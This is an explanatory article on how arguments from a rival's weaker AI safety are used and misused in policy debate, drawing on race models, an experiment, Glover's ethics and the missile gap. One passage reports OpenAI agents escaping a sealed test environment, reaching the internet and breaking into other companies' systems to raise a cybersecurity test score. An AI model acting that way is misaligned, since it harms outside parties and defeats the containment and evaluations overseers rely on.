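# How claims about rivals' safety practices are used and misused in AI policy arguments

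## What does it mean to argue from a rival's weaker safety?

In debates over how fast to build artificial intelligence and how strictly to regulate it, companies and governments often defend their own course by pointing to a competitor they consider less careful. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, partly justifies its existence this way. It builds AI even though it regards the technology as potentially one of the most dangerous in human history. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave, calls this a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused developers to lead than to leave that position to "developers less focused on safety".

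Governments talk about each other in similar terms. On November 12, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, that Chinese models "are dangerous because they don't have guardrails on". *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, takes the quotation from Bloomberg's report of the speech. In June, Bessent had already ranked a Chinese lead as the greatest AI risk facing the United States, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026).

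The rival-safety argument holds that because a rival takes fewer precautions, one's own side should go faster, accept fewer rules or relax its own precautions. In a 2023 essay for Time, Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI scientists about the technology's risks, described the worry that if "we" do not sprint forward, "someone less responsible will". Grace noted that "we" usually means researchers in the West, or even the staff of a single company, so the argument can be made at either scale.

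Her essay also illustrates how this argument can go wrong. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that sprinting might break the ice, that Bob may sprint anyway, and that "I can sprint more carefully than Bob". Anyone in the crowd can reason this way, including Bob. If they all act on this reasoning, they all sprint, even though they cannot all be right about being the careful one.

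### What "careful" refers to

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. Whether it is careful depends largely on its safeguards, which are any measures that reduce the chance that a model causes harm. For example, it may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it, or protect it from theft.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, cites figures from a safety evaluation of R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran the evaluation using a common jailbreaking technique, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its training to refuse. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison.

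Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In the preface to its constitution, Anthropic says it will use system cards to acknowledge when a model's behavior departs from its intentions. Outsiders learn much of what they know about a developer's precautions from documents like these, which the developer itself writes.

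Some companies also release open weights, which means they publish the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run the model or alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Chinese developers have often released capable models this way, though Anthropic observes that they now seem to be keeping their best ones private.

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its precautions because the others do or might. According to an older explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the race starts when teams hurrying to be first skip some of the checks on their designs, and companies feel that they cannot stay out of the contest and survive. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote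 that no company could ease off alone under "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The words "or might" in that definition matter because a company that believes a competitor has cut corners may cut its own testing, even if the belief is false. An unfounded claim about a rival's carelessness can therefore intensify the race, just as an accurate one can.

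### Three claims that speakers run together

People who warn about a rival may be making one or more of three claims: a capability claim, about what the rival can build and how soon; a practice claim, about how careful the rival is; or an intent claim, that the rival would use the technology badly. Anthropic's paper on China, for example, makes all three and offers separate evidence for each.

On capability, the paper says American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it calls such estimates uncertain. It argues that a chip shortage is holding Chinese companies back, and cites a projection that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American chipmaker Nvidia. On practice, it cites the CAISI result and reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of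 2025, and that none of those results covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. On intent, it points to the Chinese government's censorship, its hacking of foreign companies and agencies, and its use of facial recognition and biometric data against the population of Xinjiang.

Evidence for any one of these claims does very little to support the other two. Chip output helps show how large a model a company can train, but not whether its engineers test that model before release. The jailbreak result measures how readily a model refuses, and a weak model might comply with every request and still be unable to give a criminal much help. Surveillance in Xinjiang is evidence about what a state wants, but a government that values AI as a tool of control has its own reasons to be careful not to build AI it cannot control.

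A developer with good or ordinary aims can also be careless. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a sealed test setup, gained internet access and broken into the systems of at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that the company paused its model training as a result. The episode is evidence about OpenAI's precautions but gives no reason to think the company wanted to attack anyone.

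Even a figure about practice may measure less than it appears to. The figure of 3 developers in 13 counts only those that published results. Some of the other ten may have run tests without publishing the findings, which would be a failure of openness, not a failure to test.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combines two of the claims in a single sentence of a September 2026 essay. He writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and warns that "even if" they escape these dangers, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend.) Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the passage and objects that its case for grave danger is "more asserted than demonstrated".

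The sentence joins two claims with "even if". The military claim would hold even against a rival with excellent safety practices, so it is not evidence about Chinese safety practice. The other claim is a comparison, which needs evidence about both sides. Elsewhere in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the OpenAI break-in as a warning to the whole industry and acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with "carefully preventing". Chinese developers may still be worse, but the sentence gives no reason to think so.

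Distinguishing these claims also matters because they call for different remedies. Ahead of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The two governments had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, which Washington had proposed by September, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Exchanging testing methods makes sense if the other side is careless, but it would not change hostile aims. Restrictions on chips limit capability but do not make a careless developer more careful.

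Many statements about China contain no claim about safety practices. When reporters asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he answered that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, relays the exchange from Reuters. Trump's answer is an argument from competition, which may be good or bad but does not depend on how careful Chinese developers are.

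### Four conclusions people draw

The boldest conclusion of such an argument is that one's own country should develop AI faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely discussed 2024 report that the United States must undertake a "sprint to superintelligence" before China does, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

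Others conclude that governments should regulate less. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cites Reuters for both remarks. The second claim is more doubtful, because self-regulation works only if companies maintain their safeguards without a law requiring them, and the petition's signatories, who work at those companies, say that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

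A company may also relax its own safeguards, for example by shortening its tests or releasing a model it would otherwise have held back. Unlike a reduction in regulation, this is the company's own decision and may involve no change in the law. Some developers provide for it in advance through competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises whose force depends on what their competitors do. Anthropic predicts in its paper that if Chinese developers match or nearly match American ones, private companies in both countries will feel pushed to release products sooner and without prudent safety measures.

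The remaining conclusion is that the rival should be held back. In its paper, Anthropic recommends tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Amodei had also called for controls on chip exports to China in an earlier essay. Semafor summarized his position as a demand that democracies move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

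Going faster, regulating less and relaxing safeguards all require one's own side to take more risk with its own models, but holding the rival back does not. A government can restrict chip sales while tightening its domestic safety rules, and can even treat the restrictions as a way to gain time. In his September essay, Amodei argues for pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. In Bauschard's summary of the essay, democracies could slow down by as much as their lead over China and no more, so a larger lead would allow more caution.

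Restrictions also create diplomatic problems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told The News International that the link between export controls and safety concerns has made China reluctant to discuss either topic separately. In practice, some proposals combine restrictions with going faster. The Anthropic paper that recommends export controls also recommends faster adoption of AI across democracies.

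### Use and misuse

It is fair to point out that a rival is careless. If a hospital kept that DeepSeek model off its systems because of the CAISI result, the measured weakness would directly support its decision. A speaker misuses a claim about a rival's safety by stating more than the evidence supports or by drawing a conclusion that does not follow from the claim.

Bessent's November speech illustrates overreach. He said that a Chinese model had been behind the cyberattacks that shut off refrigeration at some 150 French grocery stores. French authorities had blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the attacks, but Bessent offered no public technical evidence that the attackers had used Chinese AI. International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the allegation as not independently substantiated and denied by Chinese state media, though the denial comes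 from an interested party and doesn't settle the matter. Bessent may turn out to be right, and the US government may hold evidence that it has not released, but for now the public has only his word. His general statement that Chinese models lack guardrails also goes further than the best-known test supports. The DeepSeek model refused only 6% of malicious requests under deliberate attack, which is evidence that this model has weaker guardrails, but not that it has none or that every Chinese model is the same.

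A true claim about a rival's safety can be misused to support a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. Suppose the 94% and the 8% are exactly right and hold for every Chinese model now in use. Those figures alone would not be enough to justify an American company testing its next model for two weeks instead of six. Someone arguing for the shorter schedule would also have to show, at the least, that finishing first would prevent the harm the careless rival threatens, and that it would prevent more harm than the shorter testing adds.

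Chinese statements about the United States have to meet the same two conditions. Qi reports that, in the view of Chinese experts, Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who reject a moratorium share the same logic of containing China. Part of this claim about intent is well supported, because Amodei and Johnson both say openly that they want to keep the American lead. The suggestion that the safety debate isn't a real debate needs more evidence, because the 1,200 employees who signed the petition had asked for an international framework that would slow their own companies as well as China's.

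## When would a rival's carelessness be a reason to go faster?

A rival's carelessness is a reason to go faster only if several other things are also true. The rival must have a real chance of building the dangerous technology first, and going faster must change who builds it first. Going faster must not add too much to one's own risk or make the rival hurry too. There must also be no better option, such as an agreement that slows both sides down. The argument therefore has six premises, including the claim that the rival is less careful, and speakers tend to leave most of them unstated.

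### The premises and their best defenses

Some developers are plausibly less careful than others. Companies in the same industry often have very different safety records, and in CAISI's test, DeepSeek's model refused malicious requests far less often than the American ones did. But the case for going faster depends on how a rival will behave when it is close to building something that could cause a catastrophe, and its present conduct is only indirect evidence of that. A developer whose models are too weak to do much damage may skip tests today and adopt them later. On the other hand, a safety team takes time to build, and a company that has never run a serious safety evaluation may not learn how in the last months before a breakthrough.

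A rival's carelessness can matter even if the rival probably won't finish first, because a 20% chance that a reckless developer wins may be worth a great deal of effort to reduce. But if the chip shortage holds Chinese developers back as much as Anthropic argues, they are less likely to win, and there is less reason to take risks to beat them.

Speeding up is most likely to change who wins when the race is close, because a few weeks can then decide it. When several developers are racing, it also matters which one the faster company overtakes. If Anthropic sped up and beat an equally careful American competitor that would otherwise have won, the risk would not fall.

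Going faster helps only if finishing first also removes the danger from whoever finishes second. Otherwise the careless rival causes the same catastrophe a few months later. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could defeat a later one or stop anyone from building it. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that an advantage in AI would give a country so much control over others. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents.

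A company can speed up without cutting back on safety, for example by buying more chips or hiring more engineers while leaving its testing schedule alone. Researchers who work with the most advanced models may also be better placed to find out how such models fail. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on the size of the market. In a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

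When asked whether a rival would speed up in response, people who favor racing commonly say that China will race whatever the United States does, as Mateusz notes. A rival already going as fast as its chips allow cannot go much faster, although it can still shorten its tests. But this answer also relies on a claim about China's plans that may be wrong. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash program could start a race that its supporters thought was already under way.

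The remaining premise is that nothing else would work better. Its defenders can say that an agreement to slow down is hard to verify, that a government which neglects safety may also cheat on a treaty, and that a country which pauses alone loses its lead to the rival. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers a way to think about when an agreement could hold. Suppose that winning is worth W, a catastrophe costs D, and nothing changes if nobody builds the technology. If the other side holds back, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, where q is the chance that one's own system causes a catastrophe. This is better than holding back only when q is below W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

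Below the threshold, each side does better by building no matter what the other does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, so an agreement can hold without penalties, provided each side can check on the other.

The essay assigns both sides the same risk, q, but someone who believes that a rival is less careful must assign the rival a higher one. A side's temptation to break an agreement to pause depends on the risk it sees in its own project. Suppose building alone is worthwhile when that risk is below 10%. A country that puts its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 30% would then expect to gain by building while the rival paused. The side that is more confident in its own care therefore has more reason to cheat, and if both sides are confident, neither can rely on the other to keep the agreement.

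### The arithmetic

Most of these premises are matters of degree, so a speaker has to weigh them against each other. Let p be the chance that one's own side is first, a the risk of catastrophe if it is, and b the risk of catastrophe if the rival is. The total risk is then:

pa + (1 − p)b

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Case | p | a | b | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
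| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| One's own side speeds up, with no side effects | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| It speeds up, and haste adds 0.02 to both risks | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| The rival speeds up just as much | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Nobody speeds up, and the rival adopts better tests | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

At the starting point, one's own side contributes 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 to the total risk and the rival contributes 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, which adds up to 0.14. Raising the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the total to 0.13, so with these numbers the case for speed is correct as long as nothing else changes. But if hurrying adds two percentage points to the risk on each side, the total rises to 0.15, which is higher than if nobody had sped up.

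Suppose that going faster raises p by d and raises both a and b by h. The total risk becomes (p + d)(a + h) + (1 − p − d)(b + h), which equals the old total minus d(b − a) plus h. Going faster therefore lowers the risk only if h is smaller than d(b − a), the change in p multiplied by the difference in care. In the example, that limit is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, or one percentage point.

The break-even point shrinks as the two sides' risks get closer. If the rival's risk, b, is 0.12 instead of 0.20, the break-even point falls to 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point. Someone who believed the rival's risk was 0.20 when it was really 0.12 would accept five times as much added risk as the facts justified. Nobody can currently estimate the risk from an advanced AI project even to within one percentage point.

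If the rival does not react at all, only a rises, and it counts only when one's own side wins, which now happens 70% of the time. The break-even rise is therefore slightly larger, at 0.01 divided by 0.7, or about 0.014.

The formula also applies when both sides make the same argument. Suppose two developers are in fact equally careful, with a risk of 0.10 each, but each believes the other's risk is 0.20. Both speed up, so neither gains on the other, and the haste adds 0.02 to each side's risk. The total rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The crowd on thin ice in Katja Grace's essay is in the same situation.

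The formula leaves out how bad it would be if the rival won without causing a catastrophe. Someone who fears Chinese domination of the world, for example, can add a term for that harm, which strengthens the case for speed. But that term depends on a claim about the rival's intentions, not its safety practices.

### What models say about haste

The formula treats a and b as fixed until one side hurries, but in a real race each side decides how careful to be, partly in response to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of that decision.

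Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when µ is small.

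A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Two teams with e = 1 know nothing about either team's capability, and both have chosen safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth s to the team, because it produces a safe AI with probability s, and a loss is worth nothing, so the expected gain is εs/µ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, which lowers the expected value by ε/2. The two effects balance when s = µ/2. If µ is 1, both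 teams settle on s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%, while if µ is 2, both take full precautions and the risk is zero.

The two teams in this example have the same values and fear disaster equally. Neither is careless by nature, but at µ = 1 they still have a one in two chance of causing a disaster.

The model's best-known result is that more information can raise the risk of disaster. With µ still at 2, if each team learns its own capability but not the other's, a team with capability x chooses s = x/2. Weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to one in three. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk rises to five in twelve, or about 42%.

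A leader that can see its rival close behind has to keep its own safety low to stay ahead. If the leader is ahead by ∆ in capability and chooses safety s, the other team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − ∆. With e = 1 the other team has nothing to lose by trying, so it will do this whenever s is greater than ∆. The leader can therefore stay ahead only by choosing s no higher than ∆. If it is 0.3 ahead, its safety level can be at most 0.3, which means it has at least a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

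More knowledge can sometimes reduce the risk. With less enmity (e = 0.5) and µ = 1, the formulas give a 56% risk when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everything is public. Complete ignorance is still safest, with a risk of zero.

This information is about capability, so the result is better evidence about capability claims than about claims of poor safety practices. In the model, news that a rival has nearly caught up is enough to make a hostile leader drop its precautions. People could easily misread the result as showing that exposing a rival's poor safety practices makes a race more dangerous.

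The same reasoning gives some support to people who want a bigger lead. When both teams know how capable each one is, the leader is safer the further ahead it is, which fits Amodei's view that democracies could slow down by as much as they are ahead. But the model assigns the lead by luck, so the leader doesn't have to take any risks to get it. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that only the winner's AI matters.

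*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines whether a clear lead makes a race between two states safer. Each state's knowledge of a technology can grow from level 1 to level 3. In every period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version, which it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. But a state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. Losing the race harms a state more when enmity is greater, but a disaster is always worse than losing.

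When one state is ahead, the danger depends on how hostile the two states are and how well the laggard's inferior technology works. If hostility is moderate, or the inferior technology has little chance of succeeding, the laggard waits, and catching up would raise the risk. If hostility is high and the inferior technology might work, the laggard deploys it before understanding it, and catching up would lower the risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race. Runners who are far behind give up, and runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might be caught. Runners who are slightly behind are the most likely to cheat, because they can't win otherwise.

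The size of the lead therefore matters to someone who wants to outrun a careless rival. A lead reduces the danger if it is so large that the rival gives up, but a smaller lead that leaves a hostile rival in contention can make that rival more reckless, which means a higher b in the formula.

The model also contains a version of the rival-safety argument. Because a disaster harms both states, a leader that expects the laggard to deploy recklessly has a reason to deploy early and end the race first. Stafford and colleagues find that leaders do sometimes take more risk for this reason, but not if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. So a government can make this argument sincerely and be right about its own interests, even though acting on it makes its own deployment more dangerous.

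Helping the rival to be safer, which looked like the best option in the table, can also backfire. In one of the draft's examples, where there is little enmity between the two states, both deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each such deployment carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and they use only the safer version once they are level. A safety improvement that moved the figure from just above 20% to just below 17% would increase the overall risk, because it would tempt both states into deploying their most powerful versions. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who are more likely to deploy those versions anyway.

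### An experiment with paid players

Both models assume that the players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han studied how people actually behave. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technology race.

In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who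 tied split the prize.

A winner could still lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Across the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average player chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that they would be. A separate test of each person's appetite for gambling also did not predict who would choose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

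They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponent. In one of their regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In the regression they had planned in advance, the link was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

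The finding in the study's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is less secure. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. When the regression allows the effect of position to vary with both players' last moves, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe in rounds after both had chosen Safe, but this result is statistically significant in only one of two versions. In rounds after a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates suggest that being behind made the player less likely to choose Unsafe.

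The design limits what the experiment can show about real races. Every pair competed under the same rules, with no comparison group that lacked a rival, so the study cannot establish that competition itself made people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that the links between one round and the next may not be causal. More importantly for the rival-safety argument, a setback hurt only the winner who suffered it, so no player had a reason to speed up to protect others from a careless winner.

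The experiment provides some evidence that people match the risks they see a competitor take. If developers behave the same way, a company that visibly cuts its testing to beat a careless rival may make that rival even more careless. But players in the experiment saw each other's choices on a screen, while developers often have to rely on what others say about their competitors.

### "If I don't, someone worse will"

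People also use this kind of reasoning about their own jobs. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says that someone else would take the job if he turned it down.

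Glover points out that if this excuse works for the scientist, it also seems to work for a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody will always take those jobs too. Most people would not accept it from them. Yet a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, has trouble refuting the excuse, because the result appears to be the same whether this person or someone else does the job.

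"Someone worse will" is a stronger claim than "someone else will". If the replacement would do more damage, refusing the job makes things worse, and taking it can look like a duty. The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and can take a job in weapons research. George objects to the research, but he knows that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it more eagerly. Glover imagines a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting fired.

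Glover is not persuaded by the common objection "What if everyone acted this way?" The philosopher David Lyons had argued that the question must include a full description of the act. The scientist should therefore ask what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is that nothing would change. Leaving out what other people will do can lead to dangerous decisions. A state might disarm because the world would be better if every state did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that had. Similarly, it would be bad if every AI developer sped up because of its rivals, but no developer can infer from this what will happen if it alone slows down.

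Glover thinks looking at an action's side effects is more promising. By taking the job, the scientist gives up the chance to do something useful, makes weapons research more respectable among his colleagues, and looks like a hypocrite if he campaigns against it. If he plans to work slowly in secret, he must also keep up a constant deception, which may spread to the rest of his life. Refusing on principle can have a small good influence on the moral climate of science.

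These effects can also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer people buy it. A race to the bottom among AI developers would be such a spiral.

Side effects do not always settle the matter. Glover describes a scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and little hope of other work, who might do more good than harm by accepting a job. A leading AI company, by contrast, is likely to have large side effects because governments, investors and competitors all watch what it does. Those effects could be good as well as bad. If the company shows that a careful developer can succeed, others may copy its precautions.

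Some people would refuse the job whatever the consequences. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a passage in Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture about refusing to take part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that the refuser can avoid taking part in wrongdoing. He discusses another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Williams argued that a person who treats his own horror at killing as just another unpleasant feeling loses his integrity. Glover replies that people can examine a strong moral feeling and decide that it is mistaken without losing their integrity. He adds that the principle depends on the doubtful idea that causing harm by acting is worse than knowingly allowing the same harm.

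Allowing this excuse also raises a practical worry, which *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the paper, describes as the fear that people would use false claims of making no difference to justify terrible behavior. One of Glover's answers is that a consequentialist can consistently follow a moral rule in secret if making it public would do harm. A company or government that makes the argument in public to persuade others cannot use that answer.

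The weapons scientist also differs from an AI developer in that he fills a single vacancy, so if he takes the job, the more eager candidate does not get it. When a company joins the AI race, its rival carries on. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where no team knows anyone's capability, with µ = 2 and e = 1, adding a third team to the original two raises the risk of disaster from zero to one in three. An AI company can use the scientist's defense only if its own work leads a more careless developer to do less.

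## What happened when the United States believed it was behind in missiles?

In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. They called the expected shortfall the missile gap. Nobody outside the Soviet government could check this claim about capability until 1961, when it turned out to be false.

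Two Soviet successes in 1957 alarmed the United States. In August the Soviet Union tested an ICBM that American analysts called the SS-6, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) points out that the United States had not yet matched either feat.

The number of Soviet missiles mattered because the United States relied mainly on bombers to deter a nuclear attack, and a surprise strike could destroy the bombers on their airfields. The journalist Fred Kaplan said at the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that people had feared the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961, and the United States perhaps a few dozen.

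### The estimates and the missiles

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the intelligence branches of the armed forces issued joint forecasts called National Intelligence Estimates. Any agency could dissent in a footnote. After Sputnik, the analysts expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959 instead of in 1960–61, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

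The CIA's December 1957 estimate, *The Soviet ICBM Program*, defined a first capability as 10 missiles and a "substantial" one as 500, and acknowledged that both numbers were arbitrary. CIA officer Howard Stoertz reviewed the episode in 1968 in papers filed as the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). By his account, the 1957 estimate indicated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

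The table compares successive forecasts of Soviet launchers with the number the Soviet Union actually had. The main estimate is the one the CIA's director supported. Most of the figures come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter. The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

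| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main estimate | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, main estimate | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | — | — | — |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | — | — | — |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

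The 1957 figure was for missiles the Soviet Union could have, not launchers it probably would have, and the last estimate describes September 1961 itself. In February 1960 the Air Force and the CIA nearly agreed about the following year but disagreed about later years. The Army and Navy gave the lowest figures, but these were still far too high. In August 1960 they expected 50 launchers in mid-1961 and 200 in mid-1963.

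Later accounts give other numbers, partly because they mix forecasts with counts. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, writes that CIA analysts put the number of Soviet ICBMs at no more than a dozen. That fits the number most of the agencies thought was already in place in August 1960 ("a few—say 10"), but the CIA expected 150 within a year. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives a CIA forecast of 100 for mid-1961, but the February 1960 estimate gives 140–200.

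### How the error arose

The number 500 had appeared before the missile scare, in a mid-1950s American intelligence forecast of a Soviet fleet of 500 long-range bombers. According to Kaplan's chapter in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, CIA economists noticed that the tail numbers on new Soviet bombers ran from 20 to 24, for example, and then jumped to 30. They concluded that the factory was building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, so the forecast was about twice as high as it should have been.

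After Sputnik flew, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast. Air Force intelligence, in Kaplan's words, "essentially changed 'bombers' to 'ICBMs'" and kept the figure of 500. The new forecast rested on the same belief as the first, that Soviet leaders wanted a force large enough to destroy America's bombers on the ground.

The analysts assumed the goal, then worked out how quickly a determined country could reach it. Air Force intelligence estimated the floor space of Soviet missile factories and assumed that production would speed up as workers gained practice and that more factories would then start making missiles. The February 1960 estimate ranged from the output of one factory to the output of two. Such a calculation can show the Soviet Union's production capacity, but not what its leaders had decided to build.

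In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the agencies had begun to estimate what the Soviet Union probably would do instead of what it could do. The forecasts stayed high because the analysts still expected the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-6 widely. The SS-6 was a reliable space rocket but an awkward weapon, because it needed enormous support facilities and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. The analysts' strongest evidence, the continuing test flights, had therefore misled them.

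Other signs pointed to a smaller program. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts advising the CIA expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July 1959, but by late August 1959 it had seen only 15. In the spring of 1960, a joint working group examined about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed only the known test range, rated none as probable and listed four as possible. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had found signs of work on that scale.

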